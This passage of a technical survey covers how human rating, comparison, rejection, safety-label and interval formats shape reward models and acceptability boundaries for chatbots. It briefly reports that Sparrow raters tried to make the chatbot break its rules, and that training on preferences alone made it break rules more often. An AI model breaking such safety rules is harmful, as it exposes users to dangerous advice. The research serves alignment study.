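The disagreement also affects reward models trained on the labels. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. Alpaca-7B then wrote 64 responses to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model selected the response it scored highest. Human raters judged the selected responses against those from an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003. The table shows how much each reward model raised the win rate over that of a randomly chosen Alpaca response.

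| How people judged the picks | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| By comparing responses | +5.3 points | +11.2 points |
| By rating each response | +5.0 points | +4.3 points |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that each model does better when judged in the format it was trained on. The evidence from human judges is stronger for one format than the other. With 553 instructions, each win rate has a margin of error of roughly four points, so the second row shows no clear winner. The pattern is clearer when GPT-3.5-Turbo judges and the reward models use a different architecture, RoBERTa-Large. There, the ratings-trained model won 47.7% to 42.0% under ratings and lost 43.9% to 47.3% under comparisons. The different training objectives don't explain the pattern, because each model still did better in its own format when the researchers converted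 the ratings into pairs and trained both reward models with the same loss.

All of these reward models were trained on AI labels, because there were too few human labels to train on. People only judged the results, so the experiment can't show whether reward models trained on human ratings and human comparisons would diverge in the same way.

A developer who trains a model on comparisons would report a gain of 11 points here if they evaluated it by comparisons, but only 4 if they evaluated it by ratings. Chatbot users usually see one answer at a time, which is some reason to include ratings of individual answers in the evaluation even if the training data are comparisons.

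### Both formats from the same raters

*HelpSteer2-Preference* collected ratings and comparisons in the same sitting. Raters saw a prompt with two responses, scored each response on several five-point scales, including helpfulness, and then said which response was better and by how much, from "slightly better" to "much better". They could not choose a tie, but they could say that neither response was valid. Three to five people labelled most pairs.

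Ratings and comparisons agreed closely in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, where strength of preference had a 0.90 correlation with the difference in helpfulness scores. This is not very surprising, because someone who has just given two responses a 4 and a 2 is unlikely to then prefer the 2. Raters also scored the responses side by side, so we can't tell from this dataset how closely comparisons would agree with ratings of responses seen alone. Comparisons still added information, because raters showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases where two responses had the same helpfulness score.

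Because the prompts and responses were identical, the researchers could compare regression on ratings with Bradley-Terry training on comparisons without a difference in the material getting in the way. Their best way of training on comparisons multiplied the usual loss for each pair by the strength of the preference, m:

loss = −m × log σ(d)

Here d is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, and m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". A "much better" preference therefore counts as much as three "slightly better" ones.

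| Training | Score on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Comparisons, ignoring strength | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |
| The same, plus extrapolation | 94.1 |

Ratings did better by 0.3 points, which is too little to matter. (The paper's text lists the two scores in the opposite order from the models, so readers could easily mistake 93.0 for the comparison score.) Training on ratings first and weighted comparisons second gained 0.7 points over ratings alone. Most of this gain depended on using strength. When the comparisons in the second stage ignored strength, the score fell to 92.7. The last row comes from a technique called ExPO, which moves the model's parameters further in the direction that the second stage of training moved them.

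The combined model doesn't keep its scores on the original rating scale, which is a drawback for developers who need a boundary and one that RewardBench doesn't measure. The regression model, trained on ratings, gives scores that typically lie between 0 and 4, where 3 means "mostly helpful" and 4 "perfectly helpful". After the comparison stage and the extrapolation, scores ran from −33.5 to 2.7. The comparison stage trains the model only on differences between responses, so it doesn't fix the scale. The researchers recommend the regression model for filtering data by an absolute threshold.

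### Are comparisons more reliable?

*From Approximation to Emergence* expresses a common view when it calls comparisons "often easier and more reliable" than scores. In the most careful recent test, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 specialists in Chinese painting to rate 150 works from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and brush technique, then compare pairs of the same works on the same qualities. Five specialists did both tasks for each painting.

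The experts agreed with each other more when they compared paintings than when they rated them. After the researchers converted the ratings into choices between the same pairs, Fleiss' kappa was 0.306 for ratings and 0.373 for comparisons. The conversion removes the effect of some experts rating more harshly overall, so something else must explain the remaining gap. The coarseness of the five-point scale is a likely cause. Task order may also have contributed, because all the experts rated the paintings first and compared them at least two days later, when they already knew them.

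The extra agreement from comparisons took much more expert time, about 108 hours in total against about 7 for the ratings. One expert's comparisons, which would have taken seven hours on average, had a correlation of 0.86 with the whole panel's ranking from comparisons. Three experts' ratings, which would have taken about an hour and a half in total on average, had a correlation of 0.91 with the panel's ranking from ratings. A developer with a fixed budget might well get a steadier ranking by paying more people to rate.

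Smaller studies also found that people agree more when they make comparisons. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight participants agreed more when they compared captions than when they rated them. Song and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, found that raters agreed more when they judged translations side by side than when they marked errors in one at a time. However, the raw preferences in *HelpSteer2-Preference* had a weighted kappa of only 0.489. This rose to 0.878, above the 0.791 for *HelpSteer2*'s helpfulness ratings, after the researchers kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped pairs on which people still disagreed. This is a reasonable way to clean training data, but the higher agreement is partly a result of the filtering.

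People judging quality agree somewhat more about which of two things is better than about what score each deserves. This doesn't extend to AI raters, whose comparisons can depend on the order of the responses and on how assertive they sound. Even perfect agreement doesn't make comparisons sufficient. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves this with two hypothetical chatbots, one better on a first prompt and the other better on a second. Suppose the first prompt is about painkillers and the second about wine. Two people may agree on which answer is better for each prompt, yet one cares mostly about medical safety and the other about wine. Their comparisons are identical, so any method that learns only from comparisons must recommend the same chatbot to both, which will be the wrong choice for one of them.

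### Letting ratings fix the scale

Zhao and colleagues combine the formats so that comparisons determine the order and a few ratings determine the scale.

1. For each quality in each category of painting, they pick up to six anchors, which are paintings with average ratings near 2, 3 or 4 on which the experts agreed most.
2. They estimate a latent score q for every painting from the comparisons, while pulling the anchors towards the values that their ratings imply.
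3. They convert q into a score from 1 to 5 with the formula s = 1 + 4σ(aq + b), and choose a and b to fit the anchors.

Two different methods of estimating q gave final scores that differed by 0.16 points on average with the anchors and 0.28 without them.

The same procedure could in principle locate a boundary. If the instructions defined 3 as the lowest acceptable rating, a response would be acceptable when q is at least −b/a, the point where s equals 3. The anchors supply the constant that comparisons leave out. But anchors must be items that raters agree on, and there are few of these near a boundary. If raters agree only about A and D, the comparisons can place B and C between them, but which of them passes would depend on the shape of the curve that the researchers assumed. Using ratings also brings back differences in rater severity. The experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to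 3.65, even though they had all studied reference paintings for each level beforehand.

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots and vehicles on six kinds of feedback, including ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections, and found that several could be competitive with comparisons. A program generated all the feedback from one true reward, so ratings and comparisons could disagree only through rounding or added noise. The experiments therefore exclude by design the inconsistency that Bansal and colleagues found. *PaTaRM* (2025) uses comparison data to build a model that scores single responses. Its scores look like ratings, but no rater said which scores were acceptable.

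None of these studies asked the same raters for verdicts of "acceptable" or "unacceptable" in both formats. Raters judged the paintings by taste. *HelpSteer2-Preference* excluded unsafe content, and Bansal and colleagues combined harmlessness with accuracy and coherence in a single judgement of quality. The nearest thing to a boundary judgement is the "stop" signal in *MAVRL* (2026), which uses such signals alongside demonstrations, comparisons and ratings in a grid world, a simple simulated environment of squares. The stop signals strongly constrained the estimated reward in unsafe or low-reward areas but gave little guidance elsewhere. The ratings reliably identified the goal but revealed little about the squares around it. The comparisons gave information about more squares but sometimes led to high reward estimates for squares that the agent merely passed through often. Only the stop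 signals marked anything as off limits, and they did so without comparing it to an alternative.

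## How can raters say that a response, or every response, is unacceptable?

A rater who has to choose between responses C and D about painkillers and alcohol can't report that both are unsafe. Developers can let raters report this by asking for a verdict on each response, adding a "neither" option to the comparison, or collecting a separate safety label along with the preference.

| Design | Likely label for C and D | Likely label for A and B | What the label leaves open |
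|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject each response | Reject both | Accept both | Which response is better |
| Comparison with an outside option | "Neither" | "A" | Whether B is acceptable |
| Preference plus a safety label | C is better, both unsafe | A is better, both safe | How to weigh one label against the other |

### A verdict on each response

Accept-or-reject labels follow the ordered-category model for ratings, with a single cut point that the instructions define as the threshold for acceptability. If the cut point is 0, the probability that a rater accepts a response with latent score r is σ(r), which is 62% for B.

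Lian and colleagues, who built reward models for generated videos, had five raters label some of the same material in two ways, by passing or failing single videos and by comparing two videos. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.49 for the pass/fail verdicts and 0.35 for the comparisons. Raw agreement was 77% and 55%, but these figures exaggerate the difference because the alpha values imply that chance alone would produce about 55% agreement on verdicts and 30% on comparisons. A chance rate of 30% is possible only if raters had at least four options when comparing.

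This result is the opposite of the one for Chinese paintings, where experts agreed more when they compared. The likely reason is that raters of the videos looked for specific faults, such as deformed bodies or impossible physics, which they could recognize without a comparison. "Acceptable" is vaguer, so the higher agreement may not carry over to chatbot responses.

Verdicts also allow comparisons between responses to different prompts. Lian and colleagues built training pairs from their labels by ranking every video that passed above every video that failed, even when the prompts differed. If chatbot responses were paired this way, an accepted answer about wine would rank above a rejected answer about painkillers, although no rater had compared the two. To fit all such pairs, the reward model has to put the boundary at the same score for every prompt. The training loss still contains only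 differences between scores, so the developer must find that score from the labels afterwards, as with the R4 method for ratings.

Lian and colleagues also train on pairs of passed videos, labelled as ties, but not on pairs of failed videos, because one failure can be much worse than another. Accept-or-reject labels don't record how bad a failure is, so C and D get the same label.

### Adding "neither" to the comparison

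Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, ask raters to compare responses but also let them reject all of them. They adapt an economic model of consumer choice in which buying nothing is an option. The derivation takes five steps.

1. Each response i to a prompt has a value q_i on some arbitrary scale. Rejecting every response has a value too, b(x), which depends on the prompt. It represents how good a response must be before the rater prefers it to nothing.
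2. The rater perceives each value with a random error and picks the option that seems best. The errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve. (The difference between two Gumbel errors follows a logistic distribution, so without the rejection option this is the Bradley-Terry model.)
3. The chance of picking response i is then e^q_i / (e^b(x) + Σ e^q_j), where the sum runs over all the responses shown.
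4. Dividing the top and bottom by e^b(x), and writing r_i for q_i − b(x), gives

 P(i) = e^r_i / (1 + Σ e^r_j) and P(neither) = 1 / (1 + Σ e^r_j).

 Rejection now has a score of exactly 0, and its e⁰ is the 1 in the denominator.
5. Dividing the first probability by the second leaves P(i) / P(neither) = e^r_i, so

 r_i = log(P(i) / P(neither)).

A response's score is therefore its log-odds against rejection. A positive score means that raters pick the response more often than they reject everything.

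For C (−0.5) and D (−2.0), the exponentials are 0.61 and 0.14, and the denominator is 1.74.

| | Forced choice | With "neither" | With "neither", 3 added to both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| D | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Neither | – | 0.57 | 0.06 |

Adding 3 to both scores doesn't change the predicted result of a forced choice, but it cuts the predicted share of raters who reject both responses from 57% to 6%, so the developer can now use the labels to detect a wrong constant. If 100 raters judge this pair, about 35 pick C, 8 pick D and 57 pick neither. The developer can then estimate C's score as log(35/57), or −0.49, with a margin of error of about 0.4, compared with a true value of −0.5.

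In training, too, a forced choice leaves the average of the two scores unchanged. The label "neither" lowers C's score in proportion to 0.35 and D's in proportion to 0.08, so both fall relative to rejection.

If the rater sees only one response, the formula reduces to P(accept) = σ(r). This makes an accept-or-reject label an outside-option comparison with a single candidate, so a developer can train one reward model on both kinds of label.

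A score of 0 is a lenient pass mark for anything dangerous, because half of the raters would reject a response with that score if they saw it alone. A developer who wants 95% of raters to accept each response needs a pass mark of log(0.95 / 0.05), or about 2.9, which none of the four painkiller responses reaches.

### A test without raters

Rho and Lee's experiments used simulated raters instead of people. They took IMDB film reviews and a small language model, Gemma 3 270M, which they had trained to write positive reviews. The model received the openings of 12,000 negative reviews and wrote two continuations of each. An existing sentiment classifier scored every continuation from −1 to 1 by how likely it was to be positive, and anything above 0 counted as acceptable. To simulate a rater's choice, they added Gumbel noise to the two scores and to the 0 that stood for rejection, and recorded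 whichever was then highest.

They trained the reward model on 10,000 of these labels and used it to pick continuations of unseen reviews. With ordinary best-of-N selection, false acceptances (unacceptable continuations that the reward model scored above 0) rose from 104 when N was 1 to 210 when N was 32. The average quality of the picks also rose. Both happen because best-of-N picks the candidate with the highest estimated score, which may be a good response or a bad one that the reward model overrates. When nearly all the candidates are bad, increasing N makes it more likely that at least one is overrated.

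Their remedy generates candidates in batches and stops as soon as one passes a threshold. In the cautious setting, the threshold rises with the number of candidates. The researchers collect the scores of responses to hard prompts, for which the language model rarely writes anything acceptable, and let F(t) be the share of those scores at or below t. The threshold for N candidates, t_N, solves

F(t_N)^N = F(0).

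If 97% of responses to hard prompts score below 0, a single candidate passes a threshold of 0 only 3% of the time, but at least one of 32 candidates passes it 62% of the time. Solving the equation gives a higher threshold, which only about one response in a thousand exceeds, and this brings the 62% back down to 3%. In the experiment, the threshold was 0.60 for 16 candidates and 0.75 for 32, but it stayed at 0 in the fast setting.

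| | Best of 32 | Two batches of 16, cautious | Two batches of 16, fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable, and passed | 1,539 | 1,053 | 1,510 |
| Unacceptable, but passed | 210 | 63 | 225 |
| Acceptable, but refused | 74 | 548 | 73 |
| Unacceptable, and refused | 177 | 336 | 192 |

In the paper's main results, the cautious setting cut false acceptances by 70%, from 210 to 63, and the fast setting cut the average time per prompt by over 22%, from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds. But the cautious setting also passed far fewer responses and refused about a third of the acceptable picks. Among the responses that passed, the unacceptable share fell by half, from 12% to 6%.

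The experiment gives little evidence about whether "neither" labels are worth collecting. All three columns use the same reward model, trained with the outside option, and the fall in false acceptances comes from raising the threshold. At a threshold of 0, the method made slightly more false acceptances than the baseline. A fairer test would train a second reward model on forced choices and set its threshold with a few hundred accept-or-reject labels. The experiment also can't show whether real raters follow the choice model, because the simulated raters followed it exactly.

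### Throwing rejections away

If raters often choose "neither", a developer may be tempted to discard some of those labels to balance the dataset. Rho and Lee warn against this, citing a 1977 result by the economists Manski and Lerman. If Q is an option's true share of the choices and H is its share after rebalancing, the estimated score of response i becomes

r_i + log(H_i / Q_i) − log(H_neither / Q_neither).

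Suppose the developer keeps every label that picks C or D but only a quarter of the rejections. The extra terms add up to log 4, or about 1.4, which raises C's score from −0.5 to 0.9 and D's from −2.0 to −0.6, so C now passes. The ranking doesn't change, so a test on held-out pairs would not detect the error. The developer can correct it by subtracting log 4 from every score, but only if someone recorded how many rejections were dropped.

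Rho and Lee recommend treating a high share of rejections as a sign that the language model needs improving. A developer who only wants more informative labels can choose which prompts and responses to show before anyone judges them. This choice doesn't bias the scores in this way, because it doesn't depend on the labels.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* let raters choose "Neither response is valid", recorded as −100, when both responses were so bad that picking a winner was pointless. It excluded all of these labels before training. This is defensible for ranking because, if the choice model holds, raters who don't reject the pair pick C over D 82% of the time, the same as in a forced choice. But excluding the rejections also removes the constant that would locate the boundary.

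If the labels had been kept, they would have marked a fairly low boundary, because the guidelines reserved the option for "egregious issues". Raters were told to state a preference if both responses did what the prompt asked without a critical error, and to mark one response as "better" if it was misleading and the other was wrong. C is misleading because of what it omits, and D is wrong, so a careful rater could well have recorded "C is better than D", and the pair would have entered the training data like any other.

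DeepMind had used such labels two years earlier for Sparrow, a chatbot that could search the web for evidence, which Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) describe in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. Raters usually chose the best of two to five responses, but they could also mark all of them as bad. The training loss treated this as choosing a "phantom" response with a score of 0, which is essentially Rho and Lee's outside option.

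However, Sparrow's loss also included a centring term, which pulled the scores in each comparison towards an average of 0. As with other centred scores, that average can lie on either side of the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable responses. Developers who want zero to mark the boundary should leave out the centring term.

### When a rejection misleads

The choice model assumes that the random errors are independent, even for two responses that say the same thing. Suppose raters see B in two slightly different wordings. Each rater will accept both versions or reject both, so about 62% pick one of the two, split evenly, and 38% pick neither. Each version gets 31%, so showing B twice lowers its estimated score to log(0.31 / 0.38), or about −0.19, which changes it from acceptable to unacceptable.

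The model can also overestimate how often raters will accept a response. If D has a score of −2.0, the model predicts that raters shown ten rewordings of D will pick one of them 58% of the time, even though repeating a dangerous answer doesn't make it acceptable. Rho and Lee call independence a "tolerable approximation" for responses to a single prompt and say that similar alternatives would need a more complex model. But similar alternatives are common, because a language model often gives much the same answer twice. The simplest protection is to remove near-duplicates before raters see them, or to ask about one response at a time.

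The model also gives each prompt a single rejection threshold. The reward model learns only the gap between a response's value and this threshold, without estimating the threshold separately, so for a new kind of prompt it has to predict from the text how strict raters would be.

A single threshold is hard to defend when raters differ in severity. The nurse, with a severity of 2, accepts A, the best of the four responses, 38% of the time, while the office worker, with a severity of −1, accepts it 92% of the time. A panel with equal numbers of each accepts A 65% of the time, which gives it a score of 0.6, comfortably above the boundary. If nurses outnumber office workers four to one, the panel accepts A 49% of the time, which puts it just below the boundary even though no rater has changed their mind about it.

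A "neither" option also has to mean "unacceptable". In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), people with science or engineering degrees compared answers, and their fourth option was "Both bad / cannot judge". Under the instructions, it covered wrong or malformed answers as well as items that nobody could judge reliably. Combining the two cases is harmless in an audit of which method wins more often. But in training data for an outside-option model, a rater who chose this option because they didn't understand the chemistry would lower both scores, just like one who had found two dangerous errors. Separate buttons for the two cases would prevent this and would be easy to add.

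### Giving the rejection a text

Some projects record that a response is unacceptable by pairing it with an acceptable one. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes a dataset of 5,386 pairs of accepted and rejected responses to 2,243 prompts. In 91% of the pairs, an expert wrote the accepted response. Most prompts have two or three rejected responses from different language models, so the experts often rejected all the models' responses and wrote a better one.

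Unlike a "neither" label, this gives the chatbot an example to imitate. But the accepted text nearly always comes from a person and the rejected text from a model, so a reward model could fit most of the pairs by learning to recognise human writing. An answer like C might then score well if it were written in an expert's style.

The legal project, in which an abstention competes with attempts to answer, had a similar problem with length, because abstentions are usually short and attempts are long. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* identifies this difference as an important bias in its data, and balancing the lengths substantially improved the results. The labels came from language models rather than legal experts. When three other language models labelled the same responses, 92% of the preferences stayed the same and only 1% reversed, which is good evidence that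 the models agree with each other but not that they agree with lawyers. An outside option with no text can't cause this kind of bias, because the reward model receives no text for it.

### A preference and a safety label side by side

A rater who can choose "neither" judges both quality and acceptability in one answer. Sparrow's raters mostly judged them in separate tasks. In the acceptability task, a rater saw one of 23 rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening", and tried to get the chatbot to break it. The rater then recorded whether the chatbot had broken the rule, on a five-point scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". Glaese and colleagues merged the two "break" answers and the two "follow" answers and dropped the "unsure" ones.

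The resulting labels covered 14,576 dialogues. A rule model learned from them to predict the probability that the chatbot had broken a given rule at any point in a dialogue. Raters found a breach in 41% of the ratings for the rule against claiming feelings or emotions, but in only 9% of the 517 ratings for threats. The model therefore had fewer than 50 examples of threats from which to learn what counts as one. Dropping the "unsure" ratings removed further evidence, because they presumably came from the most borderline dialogues.

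Training on preferences alone made Sparrow's responses much more popular, but it also made Sparrow break rules more often. The finished system, which used both kinds of label, broke the targeted rule in 8% of conversations in which people tried to make it do so. It didn't get better at following the rules about medical advice, legal advice, stereotypes, insults and microaggressions. Glaese and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that there was less data for these rules, and that many of the people who gave preferences had never done the rule task and may have picked rule-breaking responses without knowing it.

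In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) collected all the labels for the same responses. A rater first marked each response as safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The rater then ranked the responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In the painkiller example, a rater might mark both C and D as unsafe, then rank D as more harmful but also more helpful because it answers the question directly.

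The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The other labels train a cost model, whose score c rises with harm. For a pair in which the first response is more harmful, the loss is

−log σ(c₁ − c₂) − log σ(s₁c₁) − log σ(s₂c₂),

where s is 1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss. Dai and colleagues explain the other two by imagining a response that lies exactly on the boundary and has a cost of 0. An unsafe label is then a comparison in which the real response is more harmful than the imaginary one, and a safe label is the reverse.

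If the costs of C and D are 0.5 and 2.0, the chance of an unsafe label is σ(0.5), or 62%, for C and σ(2.0), or 88%, for D. Subtracting 3 from both costs would leave the first term of the loss unchanged but raise the total from 0.8 to 4.1, because the model would now predict that both responses are safe. The zero point of the cost scale is therefore fixed, as in the outside-option model. Each response is compared with the imaginary one separately, so showing the same answer twice doesn't change the probabilities in those comparisons.

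Separate questions also seem to be easier for raters. They agreed with each other on 69.0% of helpfulness judgements and 66.5% of safety judgements, compared with 61.7% when they had to combine both in one preference. The gain is modest, and raters still disagreed about safety a third of the time. The cost model put 85.8% of test responses on the same side of the boundary as the raters did and ordered 70.4% of pairs correctly. (These figures are for a version trained on data from all three rounds of the project.)

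The harmlessness rankings were worth collecting even though the safety labels already marked the boundary between safe and unsafe responses. When the researchers used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost, the chatbot became harmless much less efficiently. The rankings record that C is less harmful than D although both are unsafe, so training can reward the chatbot for less harmful responses even before it produces safe ones.

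### From a label to a limit

A separate label protects users only if the training procedure treats the boundary as a limit, which Sparrow's didn't. To choose among eight candidates, Sparrow multiplied a preference score between 0 and 1 by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the response followed each rule. Suppose a response has a 0.01 probability of following one of 23 rules and certainly follows the other 22. The geometric mean is 0.01^(1/23), or about 0.82. With a preference score of 0.7, this response gets 0.57 and beats a response that certainly follows every rule but has a preference score of 0.5. In reinforcement learning, Sparrow's reward included the average of the rule scores, which dilutes a single breach in much the same way.

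Dai and colleagues wanted to maximise helpfulness while keeping the cost of every response at or below 0. They found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. Training multiplies the cost by a weight, which rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. After three rounds, raters labelled 2.5% of responses to the project's own test prompts as harmful, down from 53.1%.

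However, a chatbot can meet a limit on average cost and still give many unacceptable responses. If cost is the negative of the latent score, a chatbot that gives response A 70% of the time and D 30% of the time has an average cost of −0.45. It satisfies the limit, even though D tells users that any amount of alcohol is harmless. Dai and colleagues include an adjustable safety margin, but even if the margin required an average of −1 or lower, D could still make up 14% of the responses. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this problem "safety compensation".

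The follow-up work has changed the training more than the questions that raters answer. The dataset *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) keeps the two rankings, the safety labels and the same form of loss for the cost model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) also keeps separate reward and cost models, but objects that *Safe RLHF* gives no formal guarantee that the trained chatbot will meet its cost limit, and adds constraints that should hold with high confidence. However, a guarantee about predicted cost can't correct a cost model that has learned the boundary from the wrong labels.

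A developer can also apply the boundary to each response while the chatbot is running, as Rho and Lee's cautious setting does. A system with a cost model would discard every candidate with a positive cost and send the most helpful of the rest. If C and D were the only candidates, it would send neither. This check doesn't let safe responses compensate for unsafe ones, but it relies on the model's prediction for each response, and the cost model in *Safe RLHF* disagreed with the raters on about one response in seven.

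## What do interval and bound judgements add?

An accept-or-reject label shows which side of the boundary a response falls on, but not how much the response could change before the rater's verdict changed. If a rater rejects a reply as too blunt, the developer doesn't learn how blunt an acceptable reply can be. If the rater instead accepts anything from 30 to 70 on a 100-point scale of bluntness, the developer can apply that range to every reply whose bluntness they can measure.

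Raters can set limits of this kind on several different things, and the labels are easy to mix up.

| The rater's answer | What it records | What it shows about the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| "Response B deserves 40 to 70 out of 100" | Uncertainty about the score of one response | Whether the rater is sure that B passes, if the pass mark is known |
| "Bluntness from 30 to 70 is fine" | Tolerance for a graded property | Two boundaries, one at each end |
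| "Response C is fine if the user hardly ever drinks" | The condition for a verdict | How the boundary changes from prompt to prompt |

A rater can mark the same interval on a slider to show uncertainty about a single right value or tolerance of a range of values. Ellerby, Wagner and Broomell (2020), in *Capturing Richer Information*, explain the difference with dice. If the question is what two dice will total, the answer is from 2 to 12 but only one number will turn out to be right, whereas if the question is which numbers are on the faces of a single die, the answer is 1 to 6 and all six are right. A rater who tolerates bluntness from 30 to 70 is giving the second kind of answer, and may be completely certain of it.

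### Does the width of a range mean anything?

A tired rater might draw every range equally wide, which would make the width useless. Ellerby and colleagues tested whether people use width sensibly. They recruited 40 people, mostly from the University of Nottingham, who answered 63 questions by drawing an ellipse on a scale with a stylus. The researchers told them to draw a wider ellipse if their answer was more uncertain, varied or vague. They then changed the questions in ways that should have changed the width.

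| What varied | Example | Did the width follow? |
|---|---|---|
| A range that people could read off a chart | Pets' lifespans, such as 20 to 30 years for a royal python | Yes, with an average correlation of 0.89 |
| Visible variation | Rows of marbles with different numbers of blue ones | Yes, about one for one |
| Missing information | Some marbles in each row hidden | Yes, but by only about four-fifths as much as it should have |
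| A vague category | Counting "cars" instead of "vehicles" in a picture | Yes |
| An unfamiliar word | "Garrulous" or an invented word instead of "talkative" | Yes, with the widest ranges for invented words |
| A phrase with two readings | A recycling rate of 10% that increases "by 50%" | Not significantly |

People accurately reported variation they could see, but understated how much they didn't know. Earlier research on confidence also found that people draw ranges too narrowly. The first result is mildly encouraging for a developer who wants to know what raters tolerate, since a rater who reports a tolerance isn't guessing at a hidden fact. But the developer can't check a reported tolerance for bluntness against a true value, as one can with a count of marbles.

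In the recycling question, a rate of 10% that increases by 50% could end up at 15% or 60%. Most people settled on one reading and marked a narrow range around it, while only a minority drew a range that covered both. If a badly worded safety rule has two readings, raters may likewise give narrow, confident ranges in two different places. The developer would have to compare raters' ranges to notice the gap, because no single rater's range would reveal it.

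Letting people mark a range helped them report that they had no idea. When asked how well an invented word described them, most people circled the whole scale, although some still marked the middle. On an ordinary rating scale, a middle rating could mean "average" or "I don't know".

People liked the format. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave it 4.18 for ease of use, 4.35 for letting them communicate their answer and 4.53 for overall liking. They gave it 2.05 for unnecessary complexity. The study didn't include another format, so these ratings don't show that people would prefer ranges to an ordinary slider. Participants also didn't answer the same question twice, so the study didn't test whether their ranges would stay the same.

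### Training on a range

A reward model could learn from a range with a small change to the ordered-category model for ratings. Suppose a rater gives a response a range from L to U, and the score that the rater perceives lies somewhere inside it. The perceived score is the latent score r plus logistic noise. It is at or below U with probability σ(U − r), and below L with probability σ(L − r). Subtracting the two gives

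P(L ≤ r + noise ≤ U) = σ(U − r) − σ(L − r).

As with comparisons, the loss for one label is the negative log of its probability. Response B, the one-line warning about painkillers and alcohol, has a latent score of 0.5. A range from 0 to 1 has probability 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24, and a range from −1 to 2 has probability 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64.

The formula pulls the score towards the middle of the range, and the width determines how hard. The strength of the pull is the slope of the log-probability, which simplifies to

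σ(U − r) + σ(L − r) − 1.

Suppose the reward model gives a response a score of 0. A range from 1 to 2 pulls the score upwards with a strength of 0.61, while a range from −1 to 4, which has the same midpoint, pulls it with a strength of only 0.25. A rater who gives a wide range because they are unsure therefore has less influence than one who is sure. A developer who kept only the midpoints would treat the two labels alike.

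The same formula also covers verdicts and ratings. If U is infinite, it becomes σ(r − L), the probability that a rater accepts a response when the boundary is L. If L and U are neighbouring cut points between rating categories, it gives the probability of the rating between them. A developer could therefore train one reward model on ranges, ratings and verdicts.

Raters mark positions on a slider, so the developer still has to estimate how these convert into latent scores. If raters draw their ranges too narrowly, as people did with the hidden marbles, the formula gives their labels too much weight. The developer can reduce this weight by assuming more noise. A range, like any slider rating, shows whether B is acceptable only once a pass mark is defined. If the pass mark is 50, a range from 40 to 70 means the rater could have judged B either acceptable or unacceptable.

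### Ranges that a model computes

Some recent methods train language models on reward ranges that don't come from raters. *Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026) calculates them from the past errors of an automated judge.

1. A language model assesses responses to questions with known answers, and a small scoring model turns each assessment into an estimated reward between 0 and 1.
2. The method measures how far each estimate is from the true reward.
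3. It finds a margin that should cover the true reward at least 90% of the time.
4. For a new response without a known answer, it adds this margin on both sides of the estimate.

(The method also gives more weight to past errors on responses like the ones the chatbot currently writes, since training changes what it writes.)

Training then compares all the responses to the same prompt. For each pair, the method takes the difference between the midpoints and multiplies it by

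λ / (h₁ + h₂ + λ),

where h₁ and h₂ are half the widths of the two ranges and λ controls how much width matters. A comparison between two uncertain rewards therefore counts for less.

This can reverse the direction of training. In one of the paper's examples, seven of eight responses were correct. One of the correct responses had a range of 0.48 to 1.00, and the other six had 0.71 to 1.00. Judged by midpoints alone, the response with the wide range was slightly below average, so training would have made it less likely, with a tiny signal of about −0.002. With the ranges and λ = 1, the signal was still tiny, about +0.003, but it correctly made the response more likely. Overall, *Range-GRPO* averaged 42.7% on mathematics benchmarks and 56.6% on benchmarks in other fields. The best competing methods that also learned partly from unlabelled prompts reached 40.6% and 52.9%.

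The width of such a range reflects how wrong the judge tends to be, not how much a person would tolerate. The true rewards in the mathematics data recorded whether an answer was correct, so the ranges don't measure acceptability. A developer could use raters' verdicts as the true rewards instead, but the 90% would still be an average over all responses. If the judge is nearly always right about clear cases, the ranges could miss the true reward much more than 10% of the time for borderline ones, which matter most for placing a boundary.

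### Recording what people tolerate

Social scientists were asking people about the acceptable limits of behaviour long before reward models existed. *A Conceptual and Measurement Model for Norms and Roles* (Jackson, 1963) described the return potential model, which represents a norm as a curve. The horizontal axis shows how much of a behaviour a person displays, and the vertical axis shows how much others would approve or disapprove (the "return").

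Jackson used the model to study authority in four state mental hospitals. Staff read short descriptions of situations, such as a patient asking a psychiatrist for three days' leave to go home with his wife. They then rated six possible reactions, each more authoritative than the last, on a nine-point scale from high approval to high disapproval.

The top of the curve is the ideal behaviour, which people commonly call the norm. Jackson preferred to use the word for the whole curve, because the curve also shows what people forbid. Suppose raters score replies at five levels of bluntness, and their average approval is 3 at a bluntness of 10, 6 at 30, 8 at 50, 5 at 70 and 2 at 90, where a score of 5 means indifference. The ideal is near 50, and linear interpolation gives an approved range of about 23 to 70. Pairwise comparisons could find the ideal, but not where approval ends.

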